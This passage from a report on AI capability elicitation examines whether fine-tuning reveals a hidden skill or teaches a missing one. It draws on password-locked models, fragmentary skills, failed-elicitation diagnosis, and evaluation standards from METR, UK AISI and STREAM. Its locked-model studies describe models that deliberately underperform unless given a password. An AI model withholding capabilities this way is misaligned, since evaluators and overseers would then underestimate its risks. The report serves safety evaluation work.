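4. Did training work without supplying a component that the model lacked?

The table applies the tests to the locked model, Qu's M2 models, the models that Balesni and colleagues trained on invented facts, and a model that can write a program but has nowhere to run it. "Measured" means researchers ran essentially that test. "Inferred" means the answer follows from other results or from how the case is set up.

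| Test | Locked model | F and G model | Two-hop model, no written steps | Tool user without its tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair prompt | Yes (measured) | No (measured for one style of prompt) | No (measured) | No (inferred) |
| Sampling | Often, but not if it writes random text when locked (measured) | No for Qwen, barely for Gemma (measured) | No better than guessing (measured) | No (inferred) |
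| Few bits | Yes (inferred from example counts) | Unclear (inferred from accuracy) | No (inferred from failed training) | No training involved |
| No missing component supplied | Yes (known from construction) | Depends on whether joining is a component (inferred) | Probably no (inferred from small networks) | The tool supplies it |

The prompt and sampling tests can give different results even for a complete skill, as they do for the locked model that writes random text. Sampling shows what a model does under one prompt, and the skill may be available only under another.

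The prompt test can also miss a complete skill, because nobody can try every prompt. Fine-tuning worked much better than prompting on the programming tasks in *The Elicitation Game*. On those tasks, an evaluator without the password would have answered "no" to the first question and "yes" to the third, and only the training result would have correctly suggested that the model already had the skill.

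The tests give the most conflicting results for F and G. Qu's Qwen models never succeeded before training on the few hundred worked examples, so by the sampling test, the examples created a capability. In their caption, Donoway and colleagues treat the same kind of change as elicitation. The component test could support either verdict. These answers differ because sampling measures success on the whole task, whereas the caption is about the task's parts. None of them results from an error in the experiment.

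The tests fairly consistently indicate that the two-hop model lacked the skill, but two of them can mislead. A model that guesses city names will eventually name the right one, so pass@k alone would overstate its ability. The probabilities that Balesni and colleagues recorded are a better guide. Training taught the models to predict the practice questions but not new ones, so EDL would probably be near zero or even negative. A low value normally suggests elicitation, but here it would mean that the model had learned nothing general. EDL is informative only when performance on new questions has improved.

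The distinction between revealing and teaching doesn't apply to the tool user, because there are no bits of training to count. If a model first has to learn an unfamiliar interface, the four questions apply again, but only to its use of the interface.

### One line, no line, or a line for each budget

The case for a sharp line between revealing a skill and teaching it is that choosing an existing procedure and acquiring a missing part are different processes, however much training each takes. The coupon-collector formula gives this some mathematical support. If a learner already knows nine of the ten components, its final EDL is 3 bits instead of 30, but EDL per example still rises and then falls, at a tenth of the height. A learner with nothing missing shows no such rise. In principle, researchers could therefore tell from the curve's shape whether any part was missing, and from its height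 how much. The reported change of pattern after researchers taught a component in advance fits this view.

But the distinction between revealing a skill and teaching it depends on which components are listed. The M2 models had everything they needed if the list is just F and G, but not if it also includes "use one result as the next input". A small rise in a real training curve would also be hard to separate from noise or from the effects of learning an answer format.

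Aristotle drew a similar line in *On the Soul*. A person who has never studied grammar can be called a potential knower, because human beings can learn it. Someone who has studied it is a potential knower in another sense, able to use the knowledge at will unless something outside prevents it. A model that lacks a skill resembles the first person, who still has to learn, and a locked model resembles the second, who only has to start using what they know. The F and G model is more like a pupil who knows every letter but still has to learn to read words.

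That intermediate case is the main reason to treat the distinction as a matter of degree. The NeurIPS paper found that performance recovers along an S-shaped curve as the number of trained parameters grows, with no obvious point dividing elicitation from teaching. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) instead measures the length of the shortest program that reaches a target score when it can call the model. In its experiments on mathematical reasoning, translation and instruction following, models that had only been pre-trained could perform strongly, but this often took programs of megabytes to gigabytes. After post-training, less than a kilobyte could be enough. A skill can thus move from one end of the scale to the other without crossing an agreed boundary between elicitation and teaching.

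However, even if the amount of training needed varies smoothly, the changes it produces can differ in kind. Opening the multiple-choice lock took a few hundred examples, and so did teaching Qwen3 to combine F and G, but the consequences may differ. Unlocking one branch of mathematics also unlocked the others, whereas the joined statements that Karmim and colleagues added helped only with the people they described. A developer who recorded only the amount of training would have no reason to expect any difference. Transfer isn't a perfect test either, because unlocking doesn't always spread.

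Li and Liu prefer a line that depends on a stated budget. They begin with a formula for what reinforcement learning would ideally produce if it balanced reward against staying close to the original model. If p(y) is the original probability of answer y, R(y) its reward and β the strength of the pull towards the original model, the new probability is proportional to

p(y) × e^(R(y)/β).

Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 22,000. A solution that used to appear once in a thousand tries would then appear about 96 per cent of the time, while one that appeared once in a billion tries would still appear only about once in 45,000. With β = 0.04, the rarer solution would also become almost certain. Under the formula, any solution with some probability can be elicited. The practical limits are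 how far the model may move and how many answers the trainer can sample.

They therefore judge accessibility relative to a particular model, sampling method, scoring method and compute budget. Training that makes a rare but accessible solution more frequent counts as elicitation, and training that makes an inaccessible solution accessible counts as creation. This definition is useful for estimating what a person with limited resources could do. For instance, Qu's Gemma model counts as unable to combine F and G under the test budget, but able to under the larger training budget.

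The verdict can change even when the model stays the same. If a model succeeds once in a million attempts on average, a laboratory that draws 1,000 samples will almost certainly see no success and call a later improvement creation, while one that draws ten million will almost certainly see at least one and call it elicitation. Li and Liu accept that accessible support has no unique estimator, so two laboratories with the same budget might also disagree. Sampling also can't show whether the locked model that writes random text has the skill, unless the budget covers the search for a password.

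A budget is still the best basis for predicting what someone can get out of a model, if it counts prompts, samples and training data separately. It doesn't show what training changed inside the model. To find that out, we have to examine the parts of the skill. Qu's Qwen models could already do F and G on request, so the mixed examples neither revealed nor taught those operations. The models lacked a way to use the result of one operation in the next, and their failed attempts suggest that the examples taught them this.

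## What a failed elicitation can and cannot show

The questions that help to tell a revealed skill from a taught one apply only to a model that has improved. Often an evaluator tries many prompts and fine-tunes the model on good examples, and it still fails. The model may lack something the task requires, but it may also have a complete skill that her methods didn't reach, have all the parts but no way to join them, or need a tool that she didn't supply.

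### Reading a failure

Before comparing these explanations, the evaluator has to check that the test itself works. METR (2024), which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, sorts failures into three groups in its guidelines. A failure is "spurious" if a small fix removes it and the same fix would work on almost any task, as when the software around the model cuts off the end of the instructions. A failure is "real" if it has no obvious fix and the model might not easily learn what it lacks, as when it misunderstands a difficult technical concept. The rest are "tradeoffs", where a fix that helps with one kind of task may do harm in another. For example, checking every step reduces an agent's mistakes but may use up its tokens on a long task.

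These groups sort failures by how hard they are to fix rather than by what the model lacks, so a fragmentary skill fits none of them well. A few hundred worked examples taught Qu's models to combine F and G. That fix is easy enough for the original failure to count as spurious, but there is no reason to expect the same examples to help with every other task. METR had not tested whether failures fall into these groups, and it described its recommendations as reasoned guesses.

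Once the test works, further observations can favour one explanation over another:

| Explanation | Observation in its favour | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The methods missed a complete skill | A different prompt, or a much larger number of samples, produces complete solutions | The prompt may have supplied part of the skill |
| The model has the parts but can't join them | It does each step on request, and it improves with worked examples of combined steps but not of single steps | A lock on the whole task alone would leave the steps intact too |
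| The model lacks a part | It fails one step in several differently worded tests, and supplying that step's result repairs the rest | It may be able to use the step only inside a longer sequence |
| The model lacks a tool | Access to the tool fixes the failure without training | The tool may do the work that the evaluator wanted to measure |

Fine-tuning can miss a complete skill if the examples don't suit the model. Redwood Research notes that a model may do much worse when it imitates people than when it works in its own way. Models can work differently from people; in one set of AI research tasks, agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the human participants. Examples from a weaker model can also hold a model back. Greenblatt and colleagues saw this in their locked models and consider it a reason for caution about Anthropic's 2024 evaluation of Claude 3, which fine-tuned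 the model on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

### A broken build, from first failure to diagnosis

An invented example shows how an evaluator could combine these observations. She wants to know whether a model can repair a software build, the automatic process that turns source code into a working program. She has 40 broken projects, each with two faults, such as a missing library and an outdated setting. The second fault produces an error message only after the first is fixed. For each project, the model receives the files and the first error message and must write all its changes at once.

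She tries several prompts and then fine-tunes the model on 20 worked repairs of projects with a single fault. The model then fails all ten attempts at each of 40 projects. From these 400 failures, she can be 95 per cent confident that its average success rate on these projects, under these conditions, is below about 0.75 per cent. When she reads the transcripts, she finds that her software cut some long error messages short. She fixes this and repeats the test, and the model again repairs none.

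She then tests the steps of a single repair. The model identifies the cause of an error 92 per cent of the time. If she tells it the cause, it chooses the right change 88 per cent of the time, and if she tells it the change, it edits the files correctly 97 per cent of the time. If mistakes at each step are independent, it should fix one fault about 79 per cent of the time and two faults about 62 per cent of the time, which would be 25 of the 40 projects. No part seems to be missing, but the comparison isn't fair yet, because the model never receives the second error message and would have to guess the second fault.

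So she gives it a command line on which it can run the build itself. From here on, it makes one attempt at each project:

| Condition | Projects repaired |
|---|---|
| Command line | 2 of 40 |
| Command line, and advice that a new error can mean progress | 4 of 40 |
| Command line, with the first fault already fixed | 31 of 40 |
| Command line, after training on 20 more one-fault repairs | 3 of 40 |
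| Command line, after training on 20 two-fault repairs | 24 of 40 |

The tool is necessary but not sufficient. In most transcripts, the model fixes the first fault, runs the build, sees a new error and undoes its change. Advice about new errors barely helps, which suggests that the model isn't simply giving up an approach too quickly, a habit that METR lists among the tradeoffs. When the evaluator fixes the first fault, the model repairs the second about as often as expected from the single-step tests. The model can therefore make each repair separately, but it doesn't continue from its own first repair.

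The two training conditions help distinguish a fragmentary skill from a locked one. Unlocking often spreads to related problems, so training on one-fault repairs might have brought out the complete skill if the model had it. Only training on two-fault repairs worked, and it raised the model almost exactly to the level predicted from its performance on the separate steps. The evaluator can provisionally conclude that the model already had the parts and that 20 examples taught it to join them. She can't be certain, because unlocking doesn't always spread and a narrow lock could produce the same results. A prompt she never tried might also have worked without any training.

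METR's guidelines allow an evaluator to patch over a spurious failure and continue the run from that point, which could mislead her here. If she restored each change that the model undid, it would finish most of the projects, but she would be joining the pieces of work herself. METR acknowledges that its procedure may overestimate a model if the evaluator wrongly treats failures as spurious.

### A complete skill that ordinary prompts missed

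A model can also have a complete skill that ordinary prompts don't elicit, even though nobody deliberately locked it. Park, Okawa and colleagues observed this in image generators (*Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, 2024). They trained small networks to draw circles from a description of colour and size. The training images included large red, large blue and small red circles, but no small blue ones. They then tested whether the networks could draw a small blue circle.

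The researchers saved copies of each network during training and tested them in three ways. They gave each copy an ordinary prompt. They also gave it an exaggerated prompt, with red, green and blue values further towards blue, such as (0.3, 0.3, 0.7) instead of (0.4, 0.4, 0.6). Finally, they changed its internal activity directly by adding or subtracting the components that represent a concept such as blue.

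With the ordinary prompt, some of the five training runs succeeded after about 8,000 steps and others never did. With either of the other methods, all five succeeded from about 6,000 steps, and no method worked before then.

A network in this experiment therefore seems to pass through the states that an evaluator has to tell apart. After 5,000 steps, it had trained on blue circles and on small circles, but nothing could make it draw a small blue circle. After 7,000 steps, it could draw one, but not in response to an ordinary prompt. An evaluator who used only ordinary prompts would have recorded a failure both times.

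The early copies also serve as a control, because the exaggerated prompt should have worked on them too if it had supplied the skill. In a further test, Park and colleagues took the prompt-processing part of the network from the end of a successful run and put it into earlier copies. The copies began to draw small blue circles at about the same stage of training as with the other two methods. Later training seems mainly to have connected the ordinary prompt to an ability that was already there. When a new prompt suddenly works on a language model, a developer who has kept earlier versions could run the same control by trying the prompt on them.

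The researchers found a more lasting gap with photographs of celebrities. In two million training steps, ordinary prompts never made the network produce women with hats, a combination it hadn't trained on, but changes to its internal activity did, with improvement beginning after about 500,000 steps. These are small image generators with simple combinations of features, and Park and colleagues say the findings need further testing on real data. The results support the possibility of a natural lock in a language model but don't show how common such locks are.

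### Why opening planted locks is not enough

A failed elicitation can have several explanations, so an evaluator might rely on her method's track record. If the method reliably recovers skills that researchers planted and locked in test models, it should also reveal a capability that an ordinary model has. Redwood Research describes this kind of stress test as an argument by induction. The argument works to the extent that the real model resembles the test models.

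Unlike the skills hidden by planted locks, fragmentary skills are incomplete and usually arise naturally. Redwood Research suggests that a few diverse examples of underperformance would do much to address the concern that planted locks are artificial. A new kind of lock, such as one that responds to the date instead of a password, would add diversity. But every lock hides a complete skill, so testing an elicitation method on more kinds of lock would not measure how well it works on incomplete skills.

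Existing studies give some reason to expect the results to differ. Reinforcement learning recovered some deliberately locked capabilities but did not help Qu's two fragmentary Qwen models. These studies used different tasks and algorithms, so they aren't directly comparable. For a direct comparison, researchers would have to create fragmentary capabilities deliberately, as they have done with locked ones.

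### How to plant a fragment

Qu's M2 models come closest to such a test. Researchers would start the same way, by teaching a model each primitive until it performs almost perfectly on new inputs and keeping every example of a combination out of the training data. A general language model will still have seen other kinds of step-by-step work, so a second model, trained from scratch on the primitives alone, would show how much that earlier experience helps.

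Next, they would have to check that the model produces no complete solutions. They should sample on the training problems, because Qu's test missed the Gemma model's rare successes on them. If 64 attempts at each of 2,000 problems all failed, they could be 95 per cent confident that the average success rate was below about one in 43,000. They should also vary the prompt, for example by asking for every intermediate result or including one worked combination. If such a prompt produced complete solutions, the skill they had planted would be easy to unlock.

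The fragmentary model should be compared with two others made from the same original network. One, the locked model, would also learn the combination and then learn to show it only when given a password. The other would never learn one of the primitives. Qu's M1 models already meet this second description, so the main addition is the locked model. The researchers would then apply every method to all three models. A method that needs four examples for the locked model and 300 for the fragmentary one would be a poor guide to fragmentary capabilities, even if it worked well on locked ones.

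For each method, the researchers would record how many demonstrations, how many sampled answers and how much computing power it needs to reach chosen levels, such as 10, 50 and 90 per cent correct on new problems. They should count these separately, because a method may use less of one but more of another. EDL could measure the information that the demonstrations supply. The researchers should fix the levels beforehand, as Qu recommends for all such measurements. They should also test longer sequences to find out whether the model learned a general way to join operations or only the combinations it practised.

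To test the diagnosis, one team could prepare the same models and a second team, without knowing which is which, could classify them using component tests, partial solutions and sampling. If the second team often mistook the locked model for the fragmentary one, its conclusions about natural models would deserve less confidence.

Qu's results with 100 and 300 mixed examples provide the first few data points, but operations on five-digit strings are much simpler than the parts of a software repair. Qu suggests measuring compositional connectivity, a model's ability to select, order and move between the skills it has. If this measure predicted how many examples assembly takes across many planted fragments, evaluators could try it on natural tasks, where nobody controlled what the model learned.

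### A ceiling that depends on the budget

A locked model has a known ceiling, its score with the password. Researchers can therefore calculate how much of the hidden skill a method recovers:

share recovered = (score after elicitation − score without password) / (score with password − score without password).

If a model scores 10 per cent without the password, 50 per cent with it and 46 per cent after fine-tuning, the method has recovered 90 per cent of the gap. The evaluator then knows that further effort could recover at most four more points of the locked skill.

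A fragmentary model has no equivalent of the score that a password-locked model gets with its password. With the same reinforcement learning, Qwen3 scored more than twice as high after 300 mixed examples as after 100, and neither score measures the model's latent skill. The task's maximum of 100 per cent doesn't measure it either, because a network that had never learned F or G could also reach that score with enough training. As the evaluator allows more training, a locked model's score rises quickly and levels off near its score with the password, while a fragmentary model's score may keep rising with every increase.

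An evaluator who wants to limit what other people could do must therefore match their budget. Redwood Research recommends comparing the testing team's labour and skills with those of the people who might misuse the model. The developer can repeat the evaluation as published methods improve, provided the model stays secure on its servers. If somebody else already has a copy, a higher result will come too late to restrict access.

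Early measurements don't show how much a model could improve with more effort. METR (2024) found that OpenAI's post-training had raised GPT-4's performance on a set of agent tasks by 26 percentage points. Better prompts, better tools and more inference-time computation then added 8 points, which was not statistically significant. METR tentatively concluded that it isn't easy to improve a model dramatically once its developer has trained it well as an agent. But these later efforts didn't include training the model to combine steps, so the results don't show how much that would have added.

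Redwood Research objects more generally that stress tests can show only that a method recovers performance up to a level researchers have already observed. To plant a lock, someone must first get the model to do the task well, so researchers can't run this test on a skill that nobody knows how to bring out. For example, a model might be able to learn from its own experience over a month. This ability might have emerged without direct training, and developers might be unable to train the model to show it.

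A planted test for fragments would answer part of this objection. Researchers wouldn't need to have seen the model's best performance, because they would measure how much training it takes to reach levels they choose. But they would still need correct solutions to train on, or at least a way to recognise them, so the test can't cover skills that nobody can demonstrate or check.

Later evidence can sometimes reveal a ceiling that was invisible at the time. Park and colleagues continued training their networks and found that some eventually responded to ordinary prompts. For evaluations, METR similarly recommends having a second team try to beat the first team's score, and comparing evaluators' projections with what people later get the model to do.

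### What evaluators disclose about their effort

Readers need to know what the evaluator tried before they can interpret a reported failure. METR's 2024 guidelines call for basic fine-tuning in following instructions, using tools and acting as an agent, and for the best available scaffold, with at least written reasoning, a command line and a way to manage long tasks. Under the guidelines, evaluators should explain every test run that fell short of the best result and declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically. The guidelines recommend, but don't require, running the whole procedure on a password-locked model. They don't specify a number of training examples or an amount of computing power, and they don't call for separate tests of a task's components.

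In the elicitation protocol it published in July 2025 as part of its *Science of Evaluations* series, UK AISI asks researchers to establish a baseline, run a pilot study, fix egregious failures and record both positive and negative results. AISI also considers the skills and computing resources of different malicious users. The protocol's published summary mentions tools and scaffolds but not fine-tuning or component tests. AISI's researchers may still use these methods, because the summary gives its techniques as examples and refers to a fuller checklist. In October, in the same series, AISI explained why it analyses transcripts when it evaluates agents. Transcripts can show how a model fails, as they did in the build example.

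In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for how developers present benchmarks of chemical and biological capabilities in the reports they publish with their models. They consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. Under the standard, developers should identify the exact version of the model, list the safety measures active during the test and describe their elicitation techniques in sufficient detail. They should also give the number of runs, any results under alternative conditions, and what result would rule a dangerous capability in or out.

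McCaslin and colleagues wrote the standard because many reports omitted basic information about methods. Readers of some reports can't tell whether a low score reflects the limits of the model, weak elicitation or safeguards that a determined user might get around. The standard's summary checklist doesn't mention tests of separate components, although a developer could include them among the alternative conditions. An evaluation could therefore meet the standard without showing whether a skill is fragmentary or absent.

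Guidance for agents is still spread across several documents. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document on the website of Singapore's AI Safety Institute, applies in part to agents but leaves scaffold design to other publications, including METR's example protocol. Scaffolds matter a great deal for fragmentary capabilities because a scaffold may carry results from one step to the next, which the model can't do alone.

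A failure report is much more useful when the evaluator states the conditions along with the score. In the build example, she could write that the model had a command line and one attempt at each project, and that before training it performed each step of a repair correctly at least 88 per cent of the time. She could add that it repaired 3 of 40 projects after training on one-fault repairs and 24 of 40 after training on 20 two-fault repairs. A reader would then know that the original score of zero was a poor guide to what someone with 20 suitable examples could achieve.
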